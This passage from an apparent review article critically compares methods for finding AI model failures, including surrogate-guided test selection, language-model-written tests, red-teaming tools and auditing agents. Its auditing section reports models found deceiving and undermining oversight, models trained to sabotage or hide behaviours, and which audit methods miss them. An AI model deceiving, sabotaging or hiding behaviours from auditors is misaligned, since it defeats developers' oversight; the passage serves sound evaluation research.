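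Newer models fail less often, even on prompts that ask for something harmful. On BlenderBot, 100 random BAD messages would give the surrogate about 25 failures to learn from. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* found a 0.63% failure rate for Gemma 3n E4B, and at that rate 100 random prompts would more likely than not give no failures. This comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differ.

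A guided search also gains little when nearly every prompt gets the same response. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that uses past replies to decide which prompts to run again when estimating a benchmark result. On tests of AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer replies than sampling every prompt equally, and on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench it needed fewer than half as many. It had little advantage on JailbreakBench, where the model's refusal behaviour was the same for nearly all prompts.

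ProEval avoids this problem by searching for wrong answers instead of harmful replies. Even fairly strong models get enough reasoning questions wrong for a surrogate to learn from.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

Bayesian red teaming starts without any results and has to use part of its budget on random messages. Huang and colleagues instead start ProEval's Gaussian process with results from previously tested models. This works if models tend to fail on the same questions. Huang and colleagues found that the results of every pair of models were positively correlated on two reasoning benchmarks.

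If the earlier models answered the same questions, ProEval doesn't need the questions' text. The expected score of a question is the share of earlier models that got it wrong. The covariance of two questions depends on whether the same models got both wrong. Suppose models A and B failed questions 1 and 2 but passed question 3, while C and D did the opposite. Each question starts with a predicted failure probability of 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.1, a new model's failure on question 1 raises the prediction for question 2 to about 0.88 and lowers the prediction for question 3 to about 0.12.

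A newly written question has no such record, so ProEval relies on embeddings instead. It can use them as they are or first adjust them with a small neural network trained on the earlier models' results.

### Choosing questions and writing new ones

To search a pool for failures, ProEval keeps the questions for which *μ* + *βσ* is at least a threshold *λ*, and runs the one with the largest uncertainty. (Here, unlike with robustness, a high score means failure.) Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0, and three questions have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The question at 0.4 misses the threshold. Of the other two, the rule picks the one at 0.6 because its result would give the surrogate more information, even though the one at 0.9 is more likely to produce a failure. Huang and colleagues call this level-set rule *superlevel-set sampling*.

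ProEval can also generate questions that are not in the pool. It uses the same rule to select a few questions, called *anchors*, and gives them to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, as examples of questions that AI models have failed. Gemini 3 Pro then writes a new question with the same pattern of reasoning, along with a worked solution and a reference answer. The surrogate therefore influences which examples Gemini 3 Pro receives, but it does not score the new question before the target model answers it.

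New questions tend to copy the subject of the anchors as well as their difficulty, so anchors about counting apples lead to more questions about apples. A third version therefore also assigns a topic, and the writer has to move the anchors' reasoning pattern into it. ProEval treats the choice of topic as a multi-armed bandit problem. At each step it picks the topic with the largest value of

(failures on the topic / *n*) + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

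where *n* is the number of tests on that topic so far and *t* is the number of tests in total. After 50 tests, a topic with three failures in ten tests gets 0.30 + 0.88 = 1.18. One with no failures in two tests gets 1.98, so it comes next. With only 100 tests and perhaps 20 topics, the second term dominates and the tests spread out almost evenly, whatever the results.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

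Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. Each run used 100 tests. The next table shows the results with unadjusted embeddings. Higher entropy and embedding diversity mean more varied tests.

| Method | StrategyQA failures | Topic entropy | Embedding diversity | GSM8K failures | Topic entropy | Embedding diversity |
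|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, surrogate | 48.0% | 71.9% | 0.71 | 30.0% | 75.8% | 0.70 |
| Pool, random | 17.3% | 68.4% | 1.00 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 1.00 |
| New questions, surrogate's anchors | 40.3% | 95.2% | 0.95 | 27.7% | 96.2% | 0.99 |
| New questions, surrogate's anchors and bandit topics | 26.0% | 99.0% | 1.00 | 31.3% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| New questions, random anchors | 22.3% | 99.5% | 0.98 | 6.3% | 99.0% | 1.00 |
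| New questions, random topics | 20.0% | 99.2% | 0.87 | 5.3% | 98.6% | 0.95 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 99.3% | 0.57 | 7.3% | 99.6% | 0.78 |

In the pools, the surrogate's lift was 2.8 on StrategyQA and 4.3 on GSM8K. It found its first failure after three or four tests on average, while random testing needed nine to 12. These results are good by the standards of the previous section, but the comparison leaves out an obvious baseline. Since models tend to fail on the same questions, a tester could simply run the questions that most other models got wrong. Lee and colleagues' ranking by offensiveness was a similarly simple rule, and it performed strongly.

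Guidance clearly helped on GSM8K, where 31.3% of the new questions written with anchors and topics caused failures, compared with 7.3% of those written without guidance. Results on StrategyQA were mixed. The failure rate was 30.3% without guidance and ranged from 26.0% to 40.3% with it, and both versions with adjusted embeddings reached 33.0%.

Chance could account for some of these differences. Huang and colleagues describe ten runs per method, but every failure rate in the published table is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which is what three runs of 100 tests would give. If each method had 300 tests, chance could easily produce differences of less than about seven percentage points, and only the method with the 40.3% failure rate would be clearly better than the unguided writer.

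The unguided writer's 30.3% is also strange. In the same experiment, its questions made Gemma 3 27B fail only 20.5% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 15.2%, although both models failed more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guided questions. When Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with five other writers, unguided questions made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail between 6.5% and 15.1% of the time. The low embedding diversity of 0.57 suggests that the writer may have produced many versions of a few questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash happened to get wrong. On the four other target models, guidance multiplied the StrategyQA failure rate by 2.4 to 3.7, which is probably closer to its usual effect.

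### Random anchors

The guided writer has two advantages over the unguided one. It gets examples, called anchors, and the surrogate chooses them. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues also gave the writer random anchors. On GSM8K, the failure rate was 27.7% with the surrogate's anchors and 6.3% with random ones. That drop is large enough to account for nearly all of the guided writer's gain, but the choice of anchors may not be the only cause, because the instructions also differed. The writer was told to mimic the reasoning pattern of the surrogate's anchors, and the GSM8K instructions for random anchors leave out that line.

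The StrategyQA instructions include it in both cases, so that comparison is cleaner. The failure rate was 40.3% with the surrogate's anchors and 22.3% with random ones, a factor of 1.8. But the writer was told that AI models had failed the random questions, although Gemini 2.5 Flash answers most of the pool correctly. Easy examples with this label may have hurt the writer's results, since it did better with no examples.

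The test therefore shows that hard anchors work better than random ones, but not that finding them requires a Gaussian process. A tester could run random questions until a few fail and use those as anchors. At the random failure rates above, collecting three to five failures would take about 17 to 29 tests on StrategyQA and 43 to 71 on GSM8K. The surrogate could therefore save a large part of a 100-test budget on GSM8K, but only a modest part on StrategyQA. Nobody has published a version of the test that uses randomly found failures as anchors, which would settle whether the Gaussian process is needed.

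### Measuring variety

Judging by failure rate alone would favor a search that asks one hard question a hundred times, so both systems also measure variety. Lee and colleagues use Self-BLEU, which detects repeated wording but not repeated meaning, so two paraphrases with few words in common would count as very different. Lower scores mean more variety. On the Bloom questions, the failures from their search's edited messages scored 48.6, compared with 51.6 for random testing and 58.9 for the trained language model.

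ProEval's *embedding diversity* is better at detecting paraphrases. It computes the similarity of every pair of embeddings for 100 texts, then puts the determinant of the resulting matrix on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The determinant measures the volume that the embeddings span, which is close to zero if several of them point in nearly the same direction.

*Topic entropy* measures how evenly the tests are spread over topics. With *p*<sub>*i*</sub> as the share of tests on topic *i*, and *T* topics, it is

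−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / log *T*.

Four topics with equal shares give 100%, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 12%.

Huang and colleagues also average the two into an overall score, but their formula halves the embedding diversity first. The score therefore can't exceed 0.75, although they describe scores of 0.90 and above as a sign of highly distinct failures. One version's score of 0.74 is close to this maximum.

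The figures probably describe all the tests a method chose, including those the model passed. Random testing found about seven GSM8K failures per run, so even ten runs would yield only about 70, and the embedding measure needs 100. The failures could be similar to one another even if the tests as a whole are varied.

With that caveat, the pool results show a trade-off between failure rate and diversity. On StrategyQA, the surrogate raised the failure rate from 17.3% to 48.0% but lowered embedding diversity from 1.00 to 0.71. Topic entropy did not fall, so the search covered as wide a range of subjects as random testing but picked questions that were more alike. For new questions on StrategyQA, adding topics raised embedding diversity only slightly, from 0.95 to 1.00, and cut the failure rate sharply, from 40.3% to 26.0%. Random topics also cut the unguided writer's failure rate, from 30.3%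 to 20.0%. On GSM8K, adding topics did not clearly lower the failure rate.

None of these measures accounts for why the model failed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbeLLM* that embeddings of questions group them by subject and so mix different kinds of error. Their tool therefore adds a description of each mistake before computing the embedding. Questions about shops, trains and gardens can then be grouped together if they all expose the same confusion about percentages, which a developer would count as one fault. ProbeLLM searches with a tree instead of a fitted surrogate, expanding branches that have produced many failures or have had few tests.

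### Questions with wrong answers

When a language model writes both the question and the reference answer, some of the failures may be its own. Huang and colleagues solved 80 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answer was correct for 72. They then checked how Gemini 2.5 Flash had done on the other eight:

- On five, it gave the same wrong answer as Gemini 3 Pro, so the test recorded a pass when the model had failed.
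- On two, it gave a different wrong answer. The test recorded a failure, which was correct by luck.
- On one yes-or-no question, it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning, and the test recorded a failure.

From this they conclude that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. That holds for the sample of 80, where the test missed five failures and raised one false alarm. But one false alarm in 80 is compatible with false alarms in up to about 7% of tests, which is as high as the unguided writer's entire failure rate on GSM8K.

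The paper's appendix also gives reason for caution. Two of the five maths failures it shows from the guided search have no consistent answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 trivia questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 11.25 right answers. In the other, one condition makes Quinton 25.5 years old and another makes him about 13. A model could only be marked right on these by matching the answer Gemini 3 Pro had written.

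Huang and colleagues argue that such errors don't affect the comparison because all methods use the same writer. That would hold if the writer made mistakes equally often under each method, but the anchors encourage longer, more complicated questions, which are easier to get wrong. The hand check doesn't separate results by method, but only three of the 80 questions had a wrong reference answer and counted as failures. Unless such errors are much more common in guided searches, they can't explain a gap of more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. ProbeLLM reduces the risk by giving its writer web search and a Python interpreter to check reference answers.

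### Estimating average performance

The same Gaussian process can estimate how often a model fails on a whole benchmark. ProEval predicts the model's score on every question, including the ones it didn't run, and averages the predictions, a method called *Bayesian quadrature*. The next table shows the published estimation errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over nine benchmarks, when the tester runs 1% of each benchmark (7 to 20 questions).

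| Source of the predictions | How ProEval picks the questions | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average of a random sample) | at random | 6.7 |
| Other models' results on the same questions | at random | 2.7 |
| Other models' results on the same questions | to reduce uncertainty | 1.5 |
| Embeddings, unadjusted | to reduce uncertainty | 10.6 |
| Embeddings, adjusted | to reduce uncertainty | 7.3 |

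Most of the improvement comes from the other models' results, and choosing questions carefully adds less. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval often gets within one percentage point of the true rate after one or two questions, while other methods need eight to 65 times as many. One or two answers give very little information about a model, so an estimate that good must come almost entirely from how similar models did.

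Embeddings worked well for finding failures, but for estimation they were no better on average than a plain random sample. Finding failures takes only a good ranking, while an estimate also needs accurate probabilities. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) found that, without a step that adapts the questions to the method, surrogate-guided selection did significantly worse than random sampling on PubMedQA's medical questions with every acquisition function tested.

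Using other models' results can also make an estimate worse, which machine-learning researchers call *negative transfer*. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, ProEval's estimate was off by 29.8 percentage points, while a plain random sample was off by 6.3. Most of the other models do very well on GSM8K, so the Gaussian process probably predicted similar performance for Gemma, which is much weaker.

This mistake is hard to correct because, when every earlier model got a question right, the predicted probability of failure on that question is zero and so is its variance. No later result can change the prediction, not even a failure on the same question. This version of the surrogate therefore can't detect a weakness that only the new model has, a limitation that embeddings don't share.

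ProEval's remedy is to group models with similar results on other benchmarks and learn only from those in the target's group. If the group has fewer than three other models, ProEval gives no estimate. It gave none in 17 of 78 trials, and its average error in the other 61 was 2.7 percentage points. Using all the other models instead gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 trials. The grouping therefore hardly improves the typical estimate, though it gives a useful warning about unusual models.

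### Other guided searches

Few other recent studies of prompt search compare a surrogate with random testing on an equal budget, and their results are mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) describes a method that chooses tests unlike those already run. The best versions judge similarity by how well two texts compress together, and they improved on random order by about 7% on a standard measure of how early failures appear. A version that used sentence embeddings had no significant advantage. Some of the tasks consisted of strings of brackets, which have no meaning for an embedding to capture.

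The gains are larger when the inputs aren't text. *Where World Models Break* (2026) uses 64 queries to search a library of 12,016 candidates for inputs on which a world model goes wrong. Random search reached the target score in 10.9% of runs, a Gaussian process with a confidence-bound rule in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%, though its lead over the Gaussian process on this measure could be due to chance.

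*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested an AI agent that handles airline customers' requests. It compared search methods by replaying them on the same 824 recorded runs, which covered 70 scenarios. Each failure scored from 1 point for a failed lookup to 5 for an action that can't be undone. The surrogate predicts failure from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, and combines this prediction with the results so far. With 50 runs, it collected 215 points on average, compared with 60 for random testing.

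A much simpler rule collected 205 points. It multiplies each scenario's observed failure rate by the points at stake and usually runs the scenario with the highest result, treating untried scenarios as certain to fail. At 300 runs, the method scored 906 points with the features and 908 without them, so the features made no difference. The totals also count repeated failures of the same scenario. A failure is worth at most 5 points, so a total of 215 means at least 43 of the 50 runs failed, and many of these must have been repeats of a few scenarios the search had already found unreliable.

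## Letting a language model propose the tests

A tester can also have a language model read the past results and write the next test, without fitting a predictor. This needs no kernel, embedding or acquisition function, and the language model's training already covers things that a surrogate would have to learn from runs, such as what a throttle does. On the simulated car, this approach often beats the best surrogates. There is much less evidence for text, because hardly anyone has tried both approaches on the same target.

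### Optimisation by prompting

The idea comes from *optimisation by prompting* (OPRO), a method published in 2024. A prompt describes a problem in words and lists earlier solutions with their scores. The language model proposes several new solutions, a separate program scores them, and only the best solutions so far go into the next prompt.

LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, adapts this to simulations that take a lot of computation. It has the language model propose one input at a time, including the first, when there are no earlier runs to learn from. The prompt gives the requirement in STL, the name and range of each input number, and the ten most recent runs in the order they happened. For each run, it lists the robustness, the output at a few moments, and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness. For the earlier run whose speed peaked at 119.6,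 the critical time is 20 seconds.

### Results on 21 requirements

The main experiment used GPT-5 mini, with ten attempts per requirement and at most 100 simulations per attempt, fewer than the 1,500 the competition allows. The next table compares the model with random testing and with FReaK, which learns a linear copy of the system. As before, each figure is the average number of simulations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets if below ten. The AT requirements concern the gearbox, CC the line of cars, NN the magnet with a neural-network controller, F16 a fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system, and SC the steam condenser.

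| Requirement | Random | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | never | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AT2 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| AT51 | 923.0 (1) | 8.7 | never |
| AT52 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AT53 | 18.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| AT54 | 932.0 (3) | 2.4 | never |
| AT6a | 74.4 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| AT6c | 185.2 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| AT6abc (the three together) | 58.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| NN | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1) |
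| NNβ (looser tolerance) | never | 30.9 | never |
| NNx | never | 192.3 | 1.0 |
| CC1 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| CC2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | 77.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| CC4 | never | 176.7 | 58.6 (5) |
| CC5 | 28.5 | 48.2 | 17.1 |
| CCx | 338.1 (7) | 110.5 | 9.0 |
| F16 | never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SC | never | 45.1 | never |

LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, the first simulation broke the requirement in all ten attempts. A surrogate can't do this by learning, because it has no results to learn from before the first run. However, the ten successes are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be. If the language model proposes full throttle in every attempt on AT1, all ten attempts run the same test.

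The language model never broke AT51, AT54, NNβ or SC, and it broke NN in only one attempt out of ten. FReaK broke all five in every attempt, after 2 to 45 simulations on average, so the limit of 100 doesn't explain the difference. Random testing needs about 39 simulations on NN, so it would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time. The language model's proposals for NN were therefore much worse than random ones. They probably followed patterns that looked sensible and happened to be safe.

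On AT51 and AT54, the robustness score is stuck on a plateau, as described earlier. On the magnet and the condenser, failure depends on how a particular neural network behaves, which the names of the inputs don't reveal. FReaK learns such details from its recordings.

A larger model helped on some hard requirements. GPT-5 mini broke CCx in all ten attempts, the smaller GPT-5 nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. But gpt-oss-20b needed 8.9 simulations on CC5, about half as many as GPT-5 mini, and broke AT54 once. All three are weak models by late-2026 standards, so newer models may succeed where these failed.

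### What the model knew and what it learned

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also ran GPT-5 nano with less information in the prompt. The most basic prompt lists the inputs by number, with their ranges and past scores, and leaves out the requirement. The others add information step by step.

| Requirement | Numbers and scores only | Names and requirement added | Output readings added | Critical time added |
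|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT6b | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| AT53 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| CC3 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CC5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |
| NNx | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On AT1, almost all of the gain came from the names and the requirement in the prompt. Once the prompt mentions a throttle, a brake and a speed limit, the answer follows from common knowledge. One gpt-oss-20b reasoning trace begins "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed". The model learned almost nothing from the search results because it hardly needed them.

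AT6b is different because breaking it requires the car to exceed a speed of 50 within eight seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds. The language model can guess from common knowledge that the car should accelerate gently, but not how gently. Giving it the names and the requirement therefore saved few simulations, while adding readings of speed and engine speed from earlier runs cut the average from 50.7 simulations to 14.2. The model did learn from results here, and much more from the readings than from the score.

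Names can also make the search worse. On CC5, the search succeeded in every attempt when it had only numbers, but in half of them when it also had names. The names presumably led the model to a plausible but wrong strategy. An engineer's wrong guess also misleads the search in πBO, but πBO gives the guess less weight as tests accumulate, and a prompt has no such mechanism.

The oddest result in the table is for NNx, a requirement that random testing never broke in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model broke it on the first simulation every time. It wasn't told what the inputs were or what it was supposed to violate, so knowledge of magnets can't explain the result. Language models probably tend to propose regular inputs, such as one value held for the whole simulation or every input set to the end of its range, which random sampling almost never produces.

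This habit may also account for part of the success on named inputs. Holding each of the car's two pedals at one end of its range gives only four patterns, and one of them, full throttle with no brake, breaks AT1. A script that tried those four first would break AT1 in at most four simulations, without a language model. The published comparison has no such baseline, so it overstates how much understanding the easy successes required. AT6b is better evidence of understanding, because the throttle that breaks it lies somewhere in the middle of the range.

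### Were the benchmarks in the training data?

The gearbox benchmark dates from 2015, and the competition publishes its reports and much of its code, so the language models may well have been trained on them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't test for this.

Some of their results count against simple recall of failing inputs. The bare prompt for NNx contained little that a model could recognise, and a model can break AT1 without remembering the benchmark. AT51 and AT54 have been just as public as AT1, so a model that had memorised failing inputs should have done better on them.

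Vaguer memory is harder to rule out. A model could have learned from papers that these cars tend to fail at high throttle, without remembering any particular input. Changing the system would test this directly, for example by swapping the names of the pedals, or altering the gearbox so that the known failures disappear and new ones appear. If the advantage survived on a car that nobody had written about, memory could not explain it. Until someone runs this test, I would treat the results on AT6a to AT6c as promising and the first-simulation wins as nearly uninformative about new systems.

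### Searching a tree of questions

When the target is a language model, another language model can write the prompts. ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, uses this approach to search for wrong answers. It first runs benchmark questions until the target has failed on some of them, then uses these failures as the roots of two search trees. In the "macro" tree, the prompt-writing model must produce a question on a topic unlike those covered so far. In the "micro" tree, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a quantity. A bandit rule, similar to the one ProEval uses for topics, chooses which tree and which question to extend.

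Each of 12 target models got 100 tests on each of five benchmarks. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% to 46% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90%. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier tools on the Llama model. AutoDetect looks for weaknesses in several stages, and PAIR, originally a jailbreaking method, writes follow-ups to questions that the target answered badly.

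| Starting questions | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

These differences are large, but they don't show that the tree is responsible. ProbeLLM starts from questions the target has already failed and doesn't count the runs it took to find them. It also gives its writer web search and Python. It doesn't include a control with the same writer, tools and starting failures but no tree.

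Some recorded failures may also come from faulty questions. In a human check, about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers were correct. If every wrong one produced a recorded failure, that would account for up to a sixth of the failures of a model with a 36% error rate. Huang and colleagues also tried two other models as question writers. All four targets had higher error rates on questions from Llama 3.3 70B than on those from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 (GPT-5.2, for instance, failed 46% of Llama's questions and 32% of Claude's). These figures suggest that a weaker writer produces more failures, although Huang and colleagues take them as a sign that ProbeLLM benefits from stronger writers. I suspect that the weaker writer made more mistakes in its questions and answers.

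### Auditing agents

Many failures that worry developers, such as deception or flattery, appear only after several turns of conversation. An *auditing agent* is a language model that conducts the whole conversation and adapts it to the target's replies.

The best known is Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025. A person writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to explore. According to Anthropic, the auditor can then send messages, invent tools and simulate their results, or roll the conversation back to try another approach, and a judge model scores the transcript. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 seed instructions and found deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviors. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop targets from detecting that they are being tested. Anthropic has since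 handed the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* now has more than 170 seeds.

Such demonstrations show that an agent can find failures, but not how many it misses. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 known behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning a model and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It made 16 runs with each combination of model and tools.

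With ordinary chat, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. Giving it 50 Petri transcripts lowered this to 30.9%. The transcripts helped it recognise excessive deference to users, which it did in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without, but it recognised a behaviour concerning animal welfare less often, in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Petri's default seeds mostly described high-stakes sabotage, so what it could find depended heavily on what people had thought to ask for.

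The best results, 51.6% to 58.0%, came from tools in which a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the replies at once. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it got about 35%. Variety probably helped, but the batches also gave the investigator more replies to read, because tool output didn't count toward the token limit. The gains were small on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and mostly vanished on those trained hardest not to confess.

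*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier task. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Cost, feedback, repetition and records

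*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a 2026 paper on measuring what language models contribute to a task, recommends scoring candidates from every source with the same evaluator and budget. Nobody seems to have compared a language model with a fitted surrogate this way for text, so the comparison has to rest on separate experiments.

Using a language model to choose tests adds time and fees. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier took 81.8 seconds per iteration on the gearbox, whose simulation takes about a tenth of a second. On AT6a, its 3.3 iterations would take about four and a half minutes, while 74 random simulations take seven seconds. The language model saves time over random testing only if a simulation takes longer than about four seconds, and over FReaK only if it takes longer than about a minute, ignoring FReaK's own computation. The evaluation cost around $100 in fees,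 most of which probably went to unsuccessful attempts. If those attempts used all 100 simulations, LLM-Falsifier ran about 4,000 simulations on the four requirements it never broke and 533 on the 15 it always broke.

The difference is smaller for text because running the target and the judge already costs money. ProbeLLM runs 500 tests per model, at an average cost of less than ten cents per test.

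Surrogates make better use of a long series of scores than language models do. A Gaussian process uses every past score, while LLM-Falsifier's prompt includes only the last ten runs. But a language model can choose the next test using feedback that a score surrogate can't use, such as a speed trace or a chatbot's half-hearted refusal.

Without further guidance, language models also write repetitive tests. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a baseline tester's successful prompts clustered around one style, historical scenarios. Having the model write from the viewpoints of different experts raised the success rate by about 45% and made the prompts more varied. The viewpoints of ordinary users also added variety but lowered the success rate. Surrogate-guided search is repetitive too, because it returns to known failures, but a tester can measure the distance between tests and penalise those that are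 too similar.

A language model can give its reasons for proposing a test in plain words, which a Gaussian process can't do. Those reasons may not be the real ones, though, and the full reasoning of the GPT-5 models isn't available. A Gaussian process gives a predicted score for every test, which the tester can check against the result. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a tool that makes a language model's search easier to review. It saves each prompt with its source, the reply, the verdict and the evidence for the verdict, so that someone else can retrace how one test led to another. They found that different pairings of writer and judge led the search to different failures, which a reviewer could hardly discover from a list of final results.

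### Combining the two

It is natural to have a language model write many tests and a surrogate pick the few worth running. Lee and colleagues' search with edited messages comes close to this, but their experiments don't make clear how much of the gain comes from the surrogate.

The cleanest evidence comes from a design in which the learned predictor acts before the language model writes a test, rather than after. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) uses a small neural network to choose the instructions for each test, and refits the network after every result. Over 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, the success rate was 8.8% with random instructions and 45.0% with chosen ones. The writer, target and judge were the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the learned choice. The successful tests were also more alike, with an average similarity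 of 0.35 instead of 0.26. A more exploratory setting avoided this but succeeded only 15.5% of the time. The 10,000 trials are also far more than the hundred or so that most of this work assumes.

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) adds a predictor to an auditing agent. The predictor is a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations, fitted to forecast how strongly the conversation will go on to show the unwanted behaviour. The search keeps four conversations going at once. At each turn, the auditor writes two continuations of each conversation, the target replies to all eight, and the search keeps the four that look most promising, for a total of 96 replies over 12 turns.

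They tested 18 behaviours on three sizes of Gemma 3 and recorded the highest judge score, from 0 to 1, that each audit reached. On the largest model, the averages were:

- about 0.57 for Petri, with the same number of tokens
- 0.72 for the new search when it kept four conversations at random
- 0.80 to 0.81 when the predictor chose them
- 0.76 when Claude Opus 4.8 chose them, which took 288 extra calls per audit.

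The predictor helped, but keeping several conversations going helped more. Across the three sizes, random selection gained 0.15 to 0.24 over Petri, and the predictor added another 0.06 to 0.10. Some of the predictor's gain may not be real, because it learned from a judge's scores and success is also measured by a judge's score.

The predictor doesn't need failures from the model under test. One fitted to audits of the smallest Gemma 3 raised the average on the newer Gemma 4 31B from 0.68 to 0.79. This would be valuable for testing well-behaved models, which produce few failures for a surrogate to learn from. But the predictor needs access to activations, so it suits developers and testers of open models, not testers with only black-box access. It also chooses which conversations to continue after the target has replied, so the target still has to be run on bad continuations.

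Results also depend on how the language model and the surrogate share control. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) paired a language-model agent with Gaussian processes to test image-recognition systems. When the agent could consult the Gaussian processes as a tool, it did so often but chose inputs inconsistently and sometimes repeated them. The search found failures faster when the Gaussian processes instead overrode the agent on about a tenth of the steps. The tests covered only 100 and 1,440 possible inputs, and in the smaller set, overriding the agent with random choices worked about as well.

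A tester also needs protection against cases like CC5, where the language model's suggestions made the search worse. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes CALIPER, which checks a language model's suggestions against measured results during Bayesian optimisation and uses them only if the results support them. Where the suggestions helped, CALIPER did as well as a method that always used them.

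For simulators, the results suggest an even simpler arrangement, in which the language model chooses the inputs for the first ten or twenty runs and a surrogate then takes over, using the recordings. LLM-Falsifier usually succeeded within ten simulations or not at all, and FReaK reliably falsified the requirements that LLM-Falsifier could not. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose combining a language model with numerical search as future work, but haven't tested it.

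## Rare failures, failure rates and searches that find nothing

A surrogate needs failures to learn from, and a system that rarely fails provides few. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts and the tester can do 1,000 runs. The first 200 runs use random prompts and find about two failures. If the surrogate then achieves a lift of 2.5, about what *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measured for Qwen, the other 800 runs find about 20 more. The total is about 22 failures, compared with about 10 for random testing.

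Even this is optimistic, because the Qwen ranking had 771 failing prompts to learn from and this surrogate has two. There is also a 13% chance that the first 200 runs contain no failures.

If the model fails on only one prompt in 100,000, the chance that the first 200 runs include a failure is 0.2%. If they include none, every label is a pass, and the labels give a surrogate no basis for ranking one prompt above another. Even a lift of 2.5 from the start would only raise the chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 runs from 1% to 2.5%. Raising it to 50% would require a lift of about 70.

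### What a surrogate can learn from instead

Lifts of roughly that size are possible on the gearbox's speed limit, where even the passing runs gave Part-X a margin to learn from. Testers have several substitutes for pass-or-fail labels, and each depends on an assumption:

- A graded score lets the surrogate learn from runs that pass. It helps only if the score falls on the way to a failure, which it doesn't on a plateau like the one in AT51. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that when a behaviour is almost always absent from a model's replies, someone first has to construct a smoothly varying measure that tracks it.
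- The probability of one particular bad reply is a graded score for text. A tester who can read a model's token probabilities can compute how likely the model is to give a chosen harmful answer, even if it never gives that answer during testing. The assumption is that prompts which make this answer more likely also make other harmful answers more likely.
- Results from other models, which ProEval uses, help only if the new model fails where earlier ones did.
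- Easier failures of a related kind include partial compliance with a harmful request, or the mistakes of a smaller or earlier model. The assumption is that the same inputs cause the rare failure. This was only partly true of the Parking agent, whose final version passed many of the tests that earlier versions had failed.

A tester can't properly check any of these assumptions until the search finds a few real failures. The choice therefore depends mostly on what the tester can observe and how much the system resembles others already tested.

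### Correcting the rate with weights

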